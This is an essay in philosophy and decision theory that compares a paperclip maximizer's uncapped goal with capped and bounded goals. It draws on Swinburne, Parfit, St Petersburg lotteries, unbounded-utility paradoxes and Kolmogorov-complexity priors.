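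Miller uses "simplicity" as an umbrella term for whatever makes a hypothesis more probable before any evidence comes in, and he notes that this definition makes it trivial that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Langtry (2011), in *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism*, likewise takes Swinburne to mean a feature that, together with how much a hypothesis claims, fixes its prior probability. A goal has no probability of being true, so in this sense it is neither simple nor complex. The maximizer could switch to another sense, such as having a shorter formula, but it would then have to show that goals with shorter formulas are better, and nothing in the debate about God bears on that.

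Explanation is also different from justification. Swinburne is looking for a stopping point in explaining the universe, so an unexplained limit in God would be a brute fact. But an actual paperclip agent with a cap of ten thousand would have got that cap from somewhere. Perhaps an engineer typed the number, or training produced it. That history would explain the number as completely as any explanation could, but it wouldn't give the agent a reason to stop there. The maximizer has a causal history too, and it doesn't justify the maximizer's goal either.

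Some of the argument does survive. A claim about what an agent wants can be true or false, even though the goal itself cannot, so simplicity might still be a guide for someone trying to work out an agent's goal. Swinburne uses it this way himself. If I write the first chapter of my book and then the second, he would attribute to me a single purpose of writing the book rather than a separate purpose for each chapter. One shouldn't expect too much from this, though. In another of his examples, a man walks one mile at three miles an hour on one day and two miles at the same speed on another. Swinburne infers that he can walk *at least* two miles in a day at that speed. He doesn't infer that the man can walk forever, although by his own principle that would be the neater hypothesis. (It would also be absurd, given what we know about legs.)

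The goal u = X is also still more regular than a capped one, though it remains just as hard to turn that regularity into a count of arbitrary elements. Langtry raises a similar problem for Swinburne, who prefers hypotheses that postulate few properties. Being a bachelor might count as two properties (being unmarried and being a man) or as four (being unmarried, adult, male and human). Langtry also quotes Swinburne's rule that it is always simpler to postulate an absence than a presence. This rule favors the maximizer's goal over a capped one because it lacks a cap, but it favors having no interest in paperclips even more.

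### The 10,001st paperclip

The second argument doesn't rely on simplicity or explanation, so none of these objections apply to it. According to this argument, the capped agent fails to treat like cases alike, just as Parfit's man with the Tuesday indifference and the Within-a-Mile Altruist do.

Parfit stipulates that the man's indifference to future Tuesdays has no further explanation. According to *examples of irrational desires*, a more coherent set of desires would treat pleasure on a future Tuesday like pleasure on any other day.

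Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that the man is not irrational. On her view, a person's reasons depend on what they already value, so someone who consistently did not care about his future Tuesdays would have no reason to start. If she is right, the like-cases argument fails, because there is no general requirement on desires for the capped agent to violate.

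But even if Parfit is right about the man, the man changes his mind in a way that the capped agent doesn't. Parfit says the man doesn't care about future Tuesdays, but throughout each Tuesday he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. On Monday he chooses agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. On Tuesday, in agony, he wishes he had chosen Wednesday. The next Monday he will make the same choice again. The altruist has a milder version of this problem, because the people he cares about change when he goes for a walk. One can object to these changes of mind without relying on any principle about like cases. The same objection doesn't apply to the capped agent, which ranks all the outcomes the same way whether it has five thousand paperclips or fifty thousand.

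The capped agent also cares only about the total, not about which paperclips make it up, so swapping one paperclip in its pile for an identical one makes no difference to it. The altruist, by contrast, stops caring about a sufferer who moves from half a mile away to two miles away.

A different agent might number its paperclips as it makes them and value only those numbered 1 to 10,000. If number 5 rusts away, this agent will not accept number 10,001 as a replacement, even though the two were identical, so it draws a line between like cases. The ordinary capped agent would accept the replacement. If it has 10,001 paperclips, we can't pick out the worthless one, because the agent is equally willing to lose any of them. It draws its line between totals, and a total of 10,000 does differ from a total of 9,999.

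So the like-cases argument needs a stronger premise, which is that each paperclip has the same value however many others there are. Let f(n) be the value of having n paperclips, and let v be the value of one. The premise then says that

f(n + 1) − f(n) = v for every n.

If having none is worth nothing and each additional item adds the same value v, then f(n) = vn. With v = 1, this is the maximizer's utility function. The argument is valid, but the two agents disagree about its premise that each item adds the same value. That premise is plausible for cures, since each one ends a different patient's pain, but it is hard to see what would make it true of paperclips.

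### Having had enough

A defender of the cap can go further and argue that how much one already has often matters. If one glass of water quenches my thirst, it isn't arbitrary for me not to want a second, even though the two are the same. Swinburne's example of a simple desire is a desire to eat that grows when a person hasn't eaten for a long time and shrinks after a meal. He counts this as one continuing desire that varies with the circumstances, so a desire that weakens as one gets more needn't be complicated, even by the standards of someone who puts great weight on simplicity.

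A defender of maximizing can reasonably reply that thirst explains why the second glass of water is worth less. After the first glass my body is no longer short of water, but if I had been running I would want the second as well. Something other than the number of glasses determines when I have had enough. When the paperclip agent reaches ten thousand paperclips, nothing has changed except the count.

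This answer seems right to me, but it defeats only part of the reply. The thirst example shows that two identical units can differ in value because of what one already has, which refutes a general rule that identical things must always have identical value. It doesn't show that ten thousand is a sensible place for the value to change. For that, the agent would need something that plays the role of thirst, and it has nothing like that in the thought experiment.

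The comparison with thirst also suggests that a goal could weaken gradually. Each sip is usually worth a little less than the one before, until another is hardly worth taking. An agent could want paperclips in the same way, so that its interest faded without stopping at any particular paperclip.

### Levelling off without a threshold

There are many formulas for a goal that levels off smoothly. The table compares two of them with the maximizer's goal and the partial-credit goal. It gives the value of certain paperclips as a percentage of the value of the first. (The letter e stands for a constant, about 2.718.)

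| Utility function | 10,000th | 10,001st | 20,001st | 100,001st |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = X | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| u = min(X, 10,000) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| u = 1 − e^(−X/10,000) | 37% | 37% | 14% | 0.005% |
| u = X/(X + 10,000) | 25% | 25% | 11% | 0.8% |

Both smooth goals avoid the objection that the original cap draws a sharp line before the 10,001st paperclip, because under them that paperclip is worth almost exactly as much as the 10,000th. The exponential goal in the third row also has the regularity that Miller admires in scientific laws, since every paperclip is worth the same fraction of the one before it, about 99.99%.

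But the number ten thousand is still in the formula, where it now sets how fast the agent's interest fades instead of where the agent stops. One can ask "why that rate?" just as one could ask "why that cap?", and the maximizer can repeat the first argument almost word for word. The exponential goal can be written as (1 − e^(−rX))/r, where r is the rate at which interest fades. (Dividing a utility function by a positive constant doesn't change what the agent prefers.) With r = 1/10,000, this is the goal in the table. As r approaches zero, the formula approaches X. So the maximizer's goal belongs to the same family, with the rate set to zero, and someone who finds zero neater than 0.0001 will still prefer it.

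Even a formula with no large number in it, like X/(X + 1), has this problem. The 1 is the number of paperclips at which the agent has half of all the utility it could ever get. If we count paperclips in boxes of a hundred, and let B be the number of boxes, the formula becomes B/(B + 0.01), which makes the choice of number easier to notice. The maximizer's u = X becomes u = 100B, but multiplying utility by 100 doesn't change what the agent prefers.

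At least one levelling-off goal, u = log X, passes this test. Counting in boxes only adds a constant to it, which doesn't change the agent's preferences either. An agent with this goal values every doubling equally, so going from 10,000 paperclips to 20,000 is worth as much to it as going from one to two. The formula contains no threshold or rate. But log X goes to minus infinity as X goes to zero, so the agent would do anything to avoid even the slightest chance of ending up with nothing. Using log(X + 1) instead would fix this, but the 1 would be another arbitrary number.

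The logarithmic goal doesn't help an agent that wants to keep its cap, since more paperclips are always better by this formula too. But it is also awkward for the maximizer, because two agents can both want as many paperclips as possible, with no number in either goal to justify, and still value the same gamble differently. Suppose each agent can choose between 10,000 paperclips for certain and a coin toss for either 5,000 or 20,000. The agent with u = X takes the toss, because it expects 12,500 on average. The logarithmic agent is indifferent, because halving its paperclips would be exactly as bad as doubling them would be good.

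## What "maximize X" leaves to be chosen

The agents with u = X and u = log X both want as many paperclips as possible, yet they disagree about whether to accept a bet on a coin toss. So "as many as possible" doesn't fully specify a goal. A critic of the maximizer can go further and argue that "maximize X" looks free of parameters only because most of them are unstated.

### The unstated choices

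Before an agent can rank outcomes by X, it needs a definition of a paperclip, and the details make a big difference to a maximizer. If a paperclip must contain at least five centimetres of wire, a maximizer will use exactly five, since any more would be a waste. If the minimum is two and a half, the same wire makes twice as many. Nothing about paperclips favours one minimum over the other. The capped agent needs a definition too, but it can make ten thousand large, sturdy paperclips that would satisfy almost anybody's. (Some goods have a natural unit. A proton maximizer wouldn't have to choose a minimum size.)

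The agent also has to know where to count. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has written about which goals advanced AIs might develop, points out that a goal limited to "this room" is more complicated than it sounds, because what counts as a room depends on human conventions and has many unclear cases, whereas "our light cone" is precise. Alex Zhu pointed out to him that even the light cone causes difficulties if there are other universes.

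Choosing which paperclips to count is harder for the capped agent than for the maximizer. Offices around the world already contain far more than ten thousand paperclips, so an agent that only wants ten thousand to exist has already succeeded. Its goal has to be more specific, such as ten thousand in a particular warehouse or ten thousand that it makes itself. The maximizer can count every paperclip anywhere, because those it can't affect add the same amount to all its options. This fails only if infinitely many paperclips already exist, because the total is then infinite whatever the agent does.

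"Maximize X" also leaves open when to count. So far X has been the number of paperclips that exist in the end, but it could also be the number ever made, or the number of paperclip-years. An agent that counts paperclips ever made will melt down old ones to reuse the wire, while one that counts paperclip-years will start early and protect its paperclips from rust. A capped goal leaves the same choice open, since "ten thousand" could mean ten thousand at once or ten thousand over the years.

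An agent that counts paperclip-years also needs a discount rate, which sets how much less a later year counts than an earlier one. At a rate of zero, the seemingly natural default, one paperclip that lasts forever is worth infinitely many paperclip-years, and so are two, so the agent can't rank two above one. At a rate of 1% a year, one everlasting paperclip is worth 100 paperclip-years and two are worth 200. The agent can then compare them, but the choice of 1% needs a justification.

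Without a deadline, the maximizer may also have no best plan. Suppose its factory grows whenever it isn't making paperclips, so each year of waiting increases the eventual total. Waiting another year is then always better, but an agent that always waited would never make a paperclip. The partial-credit agent can wait until the factory can make ten thousand, and then make them.

"As many as possible" and "ten thousand" also leave open whether to count the total or the average per planet, though for paperclips the total is the obvious reading.

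The remaining choice is the agent's attitude to risk. An agent with u = X is risk-neutral, meaning that it is indifferent between ten paperclips for certain and a coin toss for nine or eleven. It would prefer the certain ten if it had u = log(X + 1), and the coin toss if it had u = X². *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) discusses the philosopher Lara Buchak's rival to expected utility theory, in which an agent has a separate function for adjusting the weight of good and bad outcomes. On that theory, u = X alone doesn't determine which gambles the agent will take.

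The step agent has no further choice to make here, because it prefers whichever gamble gives it the better chance of reaching ten thousand, including on Buchak's theory. The uncapped goal doesn't contain the one number that the step agent's goal does, but it needs a whole curve.

| What the agent must settle | Natural default | Does a capped goal need it too? |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one paperclip | None | Yes, but borderline cases matter less |
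| Where to count | Everywhere, or everywhere the agent can reach | Yes, and "everywhere" won't do |
| When to count | None | Yes |
| Discount rate | Zero | Only if it counts paperclip-years |
| Total or average | Total | Yes |
| Attitude to risk | Risk neutrality | Not on the step reading |

Most of these choices don't favor the capped agent, which has to make them too and then also pick its number. Risk is an exception, because the maximizer has more to choose there than the step agent. The maximizer can reply that u = X is the natural default and that any other curve would need a justification. But u = X has its own problems, which appear when an agent with that goal considers a very old gamble.

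### A lottery that beats all its prizes

In the St Petersburg lottery, someone flips a fair coin until it comes up heads. If the first heads is on the nth flip, the player wins 2^n paperclips, which happens with probability 2^−n. The expected number of paperclips is

E[X] = (1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum is infinite, although every prize is finite. An agent with u = X would therefore prefer a ticket to any finite number of paperclips. It would give up ten thousand paperclips for a ticket that pays two half the time and has a 1 in 8,192 chance of paying more than ten thousand.

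Under u = min(X, 10,000), the first thirteen terms are the same, because 2^13 is 8,192. After that, every prize is worth 10,000, and the chance of winning one of those prizes is 1 in 8,192:

E[min(X, 10,000)] = 13 + 10,000/8,192 ≈ 14.2.

The partial-credit agent would sell its ticket for fifteen paperclips. The step agent would value the ticket as a 1 in 8,192 chance of success. The ticket would be worthless to the agent that wants exactly ten thousand, because ten thousand isn't a power of two.

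Being a little cautious doesn't solve the problem. An agent with u = log X values the ticket at only four paperclips, but it would give up any number of paperclips for a ticket to a lottery with prizes of 2^(2^n). For any utility function without an upper limit, one can construct a lottery with infinite expected utility, a point Beckstead and Thomas trace back at least to Karl Menger in 1934.

### How the lottery becomes better than itself

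Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show that an infinite expected value leads to a contradiction with a principle very close to one of the standard axioms of decision theory.

That axiom is Independence, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If you prefer B to A, you should also prefer a gamble with some chance of B to the same gamble with A in B's place. So you can improve a gamble by replacing several of its prizes with things you like better. Russell and Isaacs extend this to gambles with infinitely many prizes, and call the result Countable Independence.

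1. Call the lottery S. Let S_n be a shortened version that pays nothing if the first n flips are all tails. Its expected value is n, so the maximizer considers it as good as n paperclips.
2. S always pays at least as much as S_n and sometimes pays more, so S is better than S_n, and therefore better than n paperclips. This is true for every n, so S is better than every prize it can pay.
3. Now replace each prize in S with a ticket for a fresh lottery of the same kind. By step 2, every replacement is an improvement. By Countable Independence, the new lottery is better than S.
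4. In the new lottery, the chance of ending up with 2^m paperclips is (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) × 2^−m, which is 2^−m. That is the same as in S, so the new lottery offers the same prizes with the same probabilities. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, this makes it the same gamble.
5. So S is better than S, which is impossible.

The argument fails at step 2 for the partial-credit agent. This agent values S at 14.2 paperclips, so it prefers a prize of sixteen paperclips to S.

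Giving S some exotic infinite value would not rescue the maximizer, because the derivation depends only on S being better than each of its prizes, not on its having infinite value. Russell and Isaacs also show that no certain outcome could be exactly as good as S. If an outcome is no better than some finite number of paperclips, S is better. If it is better than every finite number, it is also better than S, because S always pays a finite number.

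The maximizer could instead accept Independence for finitely many prizes and reject the infinite version. Russell and Isaacs illustrate the drawback with Lin, who values money linearly and owns a St Petersburg ticket that pays in dollars. A stranger in Long Beach offers her $100 and another St Petersburg ticket, which depends on a different coin, in exchange for hers. The round trip costs $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. She values her own ticket above any finite sum, including the $116 she would now get for it, so she goes home without trading and is $50 worse off. She would have refused the trade whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so she would have done better to stay at home.

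One of the main reasons to accept Independence is to avoid this kind of predictable loss, and Russell and Isaacs argue that this reason supports the infinite version about equally well. That makes it hard for the maximizer to accept only one of them. It might reject both, but then it would give up the theory that recommends maximizing expected utility.

In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Christiano (2022) derives a similar contradiction without assuming that the agent has a utility function. He assumes only an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before, and an infinite version of the principle that improving every part of a gamble improves the whole.

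An agent that has no limit in either direction, such as one that loves paperclips and hates staples, faces a second contradiction. Christiano gives it a lottery whose prizes are alternately good and bad, with each prize half as likely as the one before but more than twice as important. If we pair each good prize with the bad one after it, every pair is bad on balance, so the lottery seems worse than nothing. But if we set aside the first good prize and pair each bad one with the good one after it, every pair is good on balance, so the lottery seems better than nothing. The ordinary maximizer avoids this because X can't fall below zero.

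Not everyone is convinced by this that unbounded preferences are irrational. Russell and Isaacs themselves describe a Methuselah who would pay a dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough extension to his life. His preferences seem fine to them, even though he would fall into the same traps as Lin, and they admit they are "not sure what to think".

### Hidden complexity

These results changed Ngo's mind about which goals are simplest. He had argued that AIs' goals might become simpler as the AIs became more intelligent. His original examples were goals with no limit, such as making as many copies of some small pattern as possible, which seemed to him even simpler than goals with a broad limit. Scott Garrabrant, another researcher, then pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate constraints on rational choice. Ngo took this to suggest that unbounded goals have hidden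 complexity, which an agent would discover on reflection, and he rewrote the argument to use goals limited to a broad scope, such as the light cone.

Garrabrant's objection doesn't lengthen the formula u = X. But an agent that combines the formula with the usual axioms will contradict itself, so it has to choose one of several possible changes.

One option is to ignore gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. Christiano doubts that this is possible for an agent that has unbounded preferences. Suppose I might face infinitely many decisions in my life, each with finitely many outcomes. When my parents decided how to raise me, they influenced all of those decisions, so their choice had infinitely many possible outcomes.

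Another option is to keep such gambles but require that large prizes be sufficiently unlikely. If the chance of winning 2^n paperclips were 3^−n, with no prize the rest of the time, the expected number would be just two. One commenter on Christiano's post accepts unbounded utility on this condition and thinks most of the trouble comes from combining a utility function with beliefs that give it no finite expected value. A third approach, from a contributor to the forum discussion *Utility need not be bounded*, revises the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utility and some of the better-behaved infinite games. Christiano himself suggests a more drastic step for someone committed to unbounded utility, which is to give up preferences over probability distributions and find some other way to think about uncertainty.

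The agent could also put a bound on its utility, which Christiano considers the easiest solution. But he points out that unbounded utility describes what somebody wants, so it isn't clear that that person can simply reject it.

A capped agent doesn't need to do any of this. That makes the uncapped goal more complex only if the repair is a change to the utility function. If an agent already believes huge prizes are unlikely enough, its goal can stay as it is, and a capped agent might well have the same beliefs. Ngo's conclusion is therefore a reasonable suspicion, but Garrabrant's objection alone doesn't establish it.

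### The size of the universe

This problem may not arise for a paperclip maximizer. Another commenter on Christiano's post notes that physics may allow only finitely many outcomes. The greatest possible density of information, multiplied by the volume of space and time that we can still affect before the universe runs down, is finite. In that case, there is a largest possible number of paperclips, M, and every gamble has a finite expected value.

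If X cannot exceed M, u = X and u = min(X, M) are the same function over all possible outcomes. This would help the case for maximizing, because the maximizer would in effect have a bounded utility function without having to choose the bound. It would stop at M only because no more X was possible.

But the reply works only if the agent is certain of M, which would be strange. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the agent's best theory of physics allows at most 10^70 paperclips, and that the agent gives a one-in-a-billion chance to another theory that allows 10^100. The unlikely theory could then contribute up to 10^91 paperclips to the expected total, 10^21 times as much as the likely one. The agent would organize nearly everything it did around a theory it considered almost certainly false. If it also gave some credence to a third theory with a still larger limit, it might have to ignore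 the second as well.

This series may never end. Christiano thinks a realistic agent that takes unbounded utility seriously should assign some probability to encountering a St Petersburg lottery. Even a tiny probability makes the expected utility of every option infinite, so the agent can no longer use expected utility to choose between them.

The problem is particularly bad for an agent whose beliefs favour simple hypotheses. A commenter suggests, with some hesitation, that if such an agent uses the most general version of this rule and a computer could calculate its utility function, its expected utility will be finite only if its utility is bounded. Huge numbers can have very short descriptions. "10 to the power of 10 to the power of 100" takes only a few more words than "ten thousand", so a hypothesis involving that many paperclips loses only a little probability for its extra length,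 even though it involves vastly more paperclips. This is awkward for anyone who recommends the maximizer's goal for its simplicity, because a preference for simplicity in the agent's beliefs would then make that goal unworkable.

Some people respond with a "leverage penalty", which treats enormous stakes as correspondingly improbable. Christiano accepts that it may be reasonable to doubt that one's own decision could affect so much. But he thinks such a penalty makes little sense for judging how good a whole universe might be. A universe could contain a vast number of paperclips even if no single decision caused them.

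### What a bound costs

Unbounded utility causes a lot of trouble, but choosing a bounded function instead is also difficult, as Beckstead and Thomas explain with a story. God gives you a ticket on your deathbed for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and you die that night.

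Each swap looked like an improvement, but the whole series was a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, you should trade any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. Under a timid theory, you may refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight increase in risk. Under a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. An agent that maximizes expected utility can't have non-transitive preferences, so it is reckless if its utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

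Timidity can look very strange. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life would bring you almost to the upper limit of your utility, and you can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives you either 10^10 happy years or an hour of misery. The second gives you either 10^80 happy years or an hour and one second of misery. A bounded utility function can easily rank the first gamble higher, because the extra years add less utility than the extra second of misery takes away.

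A bounded agent's choices can also depend on things it can't affect. Suppose an agent has utility u = X/(X + 10,000), where X is the number of paperclips everywhere. If there are none elsewhere, making ten thousand raises its utility from 0 to 0.5. If a distant galaxy already has a million, making ten thousand raises its utility by only about 0.0001. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that the million exist, and must choose between two machines. The first will make ten thousand paperclips only if the million exist, and the second only if they don't. The agent chooses the second machine, which will almost certainly make nothing, because its expected gain is about five times as large. Beckstead and Thomas use a similar example, about a utopia whose citizens have slight doubts about their history, to show that bounded utility doesn't stop an agent from betting on very unlikely outcomes.

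A maximizer with u = X would choose the first machine. Its way of valuing paperclips is much tidier here, since it can ignore distant galaxies. But it is reckless, and Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak assumptions, a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff. If the maximizer thought there was even the slightest chance that a scheme would make infinitely many paperclips, it would give up any finite number to try it.

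Timidity is a more serious problem for some goods than for others. It seems wrong to treat 10^80 years of happy life as barely better than 10^10 years, and the same is true of cures. Paperclips are different, so an agent with a capped paperclip goal can be timid without making any obvious mistake.

### A number or a unit?

The goal u = X/(X + k), where k is positive, is bounded without being capped. Russell and Isaacs's derivation doesn't apply to an agent with this goal, because the agent never values the St Petersburg lottery above every prize. It would swap a lottery ticket for about 3 paperclips if k is 1, about 13 if k is 10,000, and about 19 if k is a million.

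The maximizer can again ask why k has that value, because k is part of what the agent wants, and changing it can change what the agent does. Imagine that two agents with different values of k can each choose between 100 paperclips for certain and a coin toss for 1,000 or none. With k = 1, the certain option has a utility of about 0.99 and the toss about 0.50, so that agent takes the 100. With k = 10,000, the figures are about 0.010 and 0.045, so that agent tosses the coin. They would still disagree if we described both options in boxes or by weight, so k is more than a choice of unit. Counting paperclips in lots of k does turn the formula into Y/(Y + 1), where Y is the number of lots, but this only moves the arbitrary number into the definition of a lot.

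The best candidate for a natural value is probably k = 1, since paperclips come one at a time. That wouldn't help with something like paint, which has no natural unit. But an agent with k = 1 would rather have 100 paperclips for certain than a 99% chance of any number, however large.

The agent could have a bounded goal without choosing k by maximizing the share of possible paperclips that exist, X/M, where M is the most its universe would allow. This share can't exceed 1, so the one-in-a-billion theory that allows 10^100 paperclips gets only a one-in-a-billion weight. Within any one universe, the agent still wants as many paperclips as possible. But it would have to define "possible", for example by deciding whether M includes paperclips that someone could have made before the agent existed. It would also prefer a universe with a million paperclips and no room for more to one with a billion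 paperclips and room for a trillion, so it would no longer always prefer more paperclips.

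## How many bits the missing number saves

Suppose the maximizer and the partial-credit agent have goals that differ only in the cap. The two agents agree about what a paperclip is, where and when to count, and how much each of the first ten thousand is worth. It should then be possible to measure how much simpler a goal is without a cap.

Algorithmic information theory defines the complexity of an object as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this measure, usually called Kolmogorov complexity, independently in the 1960s. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) illustrates it with the first ten billion digits of π. Their complexity is very low, because a formula for π and an instruction to compute ten billion digits are enough to reproduce them. Someone who only counted how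 often each digit appears would miss this, conclude that the digits were random, and transmit them one by one.

For a goal, the relevant program is one that computes the agent's utility function.

### From lengths to probabilities

A description has to show where it ends. Fourteen binary digits are enough to write ten thousand, but someone who finds them in a longer string of bits can't tell whether the number stops there. A prefix code avoids this because no codeword is the beginning of another. In one of Bédard's examples, A is 0, B is 10, C is 110 and D is 111. The string 0111010110 can only mean ADABC, and the reader can identify each letter as soon as its last bit arrives.

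Each codeword of L bits has a weight of 2^−L. The four weights in the example are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. Leon Kraft proved that the weights in a prefix code never add up to more than 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Bédard explains the idea with a monkey typing random bits at a computer. Its chance of typing a particular program of L bits is 2^−L. Solomonoff had this idea before anyone required programs to form a prefix code, and his weights added up to infinity.

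This rule is a simplicity prior, a starting probability distribution that gives more weight to things with shorter descriptions. Each additional bit of description halves the probability. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* recommends it for prediction because the total error is then at most proportional to the complexity of whatever produces the data.

A goal's prior probability is the probability that an agent has it, as judged by someone who knows nothing else about the agent. Miller defines simplicity in terms of prior probability, which is an example of what Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, calls "trivial simplicity". With the 2^−L rule, we instead measure a goal's length, L, first and then assign the probability. The claim that shorter goals are more probable is therefore substantive, and one could reject it.

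### What ten thousand costs

The first bit of a goal's description can indicate whether there is a cap. If there is, the cap's value comes next, in one of two prefix codes that Peter Elias devised for whole numbers.

The gamma code writes the number in binary and puts one fewer zeros in front than the number has digits, so the reader knows how many digits to expect. Ten thousand in binary is 10011100010000, which has 14 digits, so 13 zeros go first and the codeword has 27 bits. The delta code shortens this by replacing the zeros with the number of digits, written as a gamma codeword. For 14, that is 0001110. The digits of ten thousand follow, without the first 1, since every binary number starts with a 1. The total is 7 + 13 = 20 bits.

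With the delta code, "no cap" takes one bit and "a cap of ten thousand" takes 21, so the capped goal starts out 2^20 (about a million) times less probable. Defining a paperclip may take thousands of bits, but both goals need the same definition, so it doesn't affect the ratio. With the gamma code, the capped goal starts out 2^27 (about 134 million) times less probable. The choice of code alone changes the odds by a factor of 128.

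Neither code gives round numbers such as ten thousand a shorter encoding. In the delta code, every number from 8,192 to 16,383 takes 20 bits. But a language that can express powers can write ten thousand as 10^4. The gamma code takes seven bits for 10 and five for 4, which makes 12. To encode the power sign as well, suppose that every item has a bit in front of it, 1 for a power sign and 0 for a number. The expression 10^4 has three items, so these bits bring the total to 15. The odds against this cap fall to 32,768 to 1.

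The table gives the cost of some other caps, leaving out the first bit.

| Cap | Delta code | Gamma code | Gamma code with powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits |
| 9,618 | 20 | 27 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 27 | 15 |
| 583,217 | 28 | 39 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 28 | 39 | 15 |
| Googolplex, 10^(10^100) | more than 10^100 | more than 10^100 | 32 |

### Small caps and nameable caps

With the first two codes, a simplicity prior roughly favors small caps over large ones. In the last column, however, a cap of a million takes no more bits than a cap of ten thousand. A googolplex takes eight fewer bits than 583,217, so it is 256 times more probable as a cap, even though it is too long to write out in full.

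Numbers much larger than a googolplex also have short descriptions. Bédard's example is a tower of k twos, 2^(2^(2^…)). Describing it takes about as many bits as describing k, plus a fixed number for the instruction to build the tower.

Most numbers have no such shortcut, because there are too few short descriptions. There are 2^1000 whole numbers from 2^1000 to 2^1001 − 1, each about 300 digits long. There are fewer than 2^990 strings of less than 990 bits, and each can describe at most one number. So in any language, fewer than one in a thousand of these numbers has a description under 990 bits. Nearly all of them take many more bits to specify as caps than a googolplex does, although they are far smaller.

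A prior based on the shortest descriptions gives more weight to caps that are round or easy to name. Some of these caps would hardly affect an agent. If the universe has room for only 10^70 paperclips, an agent capped at a googolplex will never reach its cap. It would differ from a maximizer mainly in turning down some gambles on extremely large prizes.

The bit counts in the table are upper limits, since a better language might have a shorter description for any of these numbers. There is also no general method for finding the shortest description. Suppose a program could work out the length of any number's shortest description. We could use it to search for the first number whose shortest description is more than a million bits long, and print that number. The search program would be far shorter than a million bits, but it would itself describe the number, which is a contradiction.

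### Adding up all the caps

The million-to-one odds are against a cap of exactly ten thousand, so they count for less against an agent having any cap at all. As Carlsmith points out, "the murderer is a man" needs less evidence than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". Similarly, an agent is more likely to have some cap than to have this particular one.

To find out how much more likely, we can add up the weights of all the caps. In the gamma code there is one number with one binary digit, two with two digits, four with three, and so on. Each group has twice as many members as the one before, but their codewords are two bits longer, so each member has a quarter of the weight. The sum is

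1/2 + 2/8 + 4/32 + 8/128 + … = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1.

In the delta code, the numbers with n binary digits together have the weight of the gamma codeword for n. Adding these weights for every n gives the gamma code's total, which is 1.

The first bit of the description states whether the goal has a cap, so "no cap" has a probability of 1/2, and so do all the caps together. Leaving out the number makes the maximizer's description 20 bits shorter than that of a goal capped at ten thousand, but it doesn't make the maximizer more probable than the capped goals as a group.

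Much the same question has come up in the debate about Swinburne's God. In *Some Reflections on Richard Swinburne's Argument from Design*, Wynn (1993) grants for the sake of argument that any one infinite designer is more probable than any one finite designer. But he concludes that, other things being equal, the designer is more likely to be finite than infinite, because there are so many ways to be finite.

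The sum over the caps shows that this doesn't follow. An infinite number of options can have any total probability between 0 and 1 if their weights shrink quickly enough. But Wynn is right that the probabilities of the finite options need to be added up, and Swinburne can't make his case just by comparing God with one limited rival at a time.

Miller accepts that the law without exceptions has to be compared with the whole group of hypotheses that one proton has an unusual charge, that two do, that three do, and so on. He says scientists consider the law more probable than all of these put together.

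If Miller is right about the scientists, their reason can't be that it takes a lot of information to specify which proton is the exception. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 protons, so specifying one takes about 266 bits, which gives each particular exception a tiny weight. But there are also 10^80 possible exceptions, and adding up their weights exactly cancels that reduction. The total is reduced only by the bits needed to say that there is an exception.

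The same is true of caps. Since the weights of the numbers add up to 1, the total weight of the capped goals depends only on how many bits it takes to say "there is a cap". The tie arose because "cap" and "no cap" took one bit each. If "cap" had taken 11 bits, all the capped goals together would have been about a thousand times less probable than the uncapped one. So the argument that an uncapped goal is simpler because it lacks a number only works against particular caps. Against capped goals in general, a defender of maximizing has to argue instead that having any cap is an added complication.

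The tie also depends on including very small caps. Both codes put half of the total weight on a cap of one paperclip. Caps of 8,192 or more have only 5/64 of the total in the delta code and 1/8,192 in the gamma code. Anyone who has already watched the agent make eight thousand paperclips would have to start from a different comparison.

### What happens in other languages

The figures differ again in an ordinary programming language such as Python, where the maximizer's formula is X, a single character. The partial-credit goal is min(X,1e4), which has ten characters (1e4 is Python's notation for ten thousand). At the usual eight bits per character, the difference is 72 bits, which makes the odds against the capped goal about 5 × 10^21 to 1. The number accounts for only 24 of these bits, and the word "min" and its punctuation account for the other 48. In this language, therefore, even all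 the partial-credit goals together are hundreds of trillions of times less probable than the uncapped goal.

The step goal is shorter, at six characters (X>=1e4), because Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0. The goal of an agent that doesn't care about anything is 0, which is as short as the maximizer's.

The standard reply to worries about the choice of language is the invariance theorem. If K_U(x) is the length of the shortest description of x in language U, and K_V(x) is the length of the shortest in language V, then there is a constant b such that

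|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ b for every x.

The proof is simple and uses an interpreter, which is a program in U that carries out instructions in V. Putting the interpreter in front of a program written in V lets a computer that only runs U execute it. The combined program is longer than the original by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every program in V. The same argument works with U and V swapped. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, present the theorem as a conversation with a student, who finds it funny that complexity should be a whole number "defined up to a constant".

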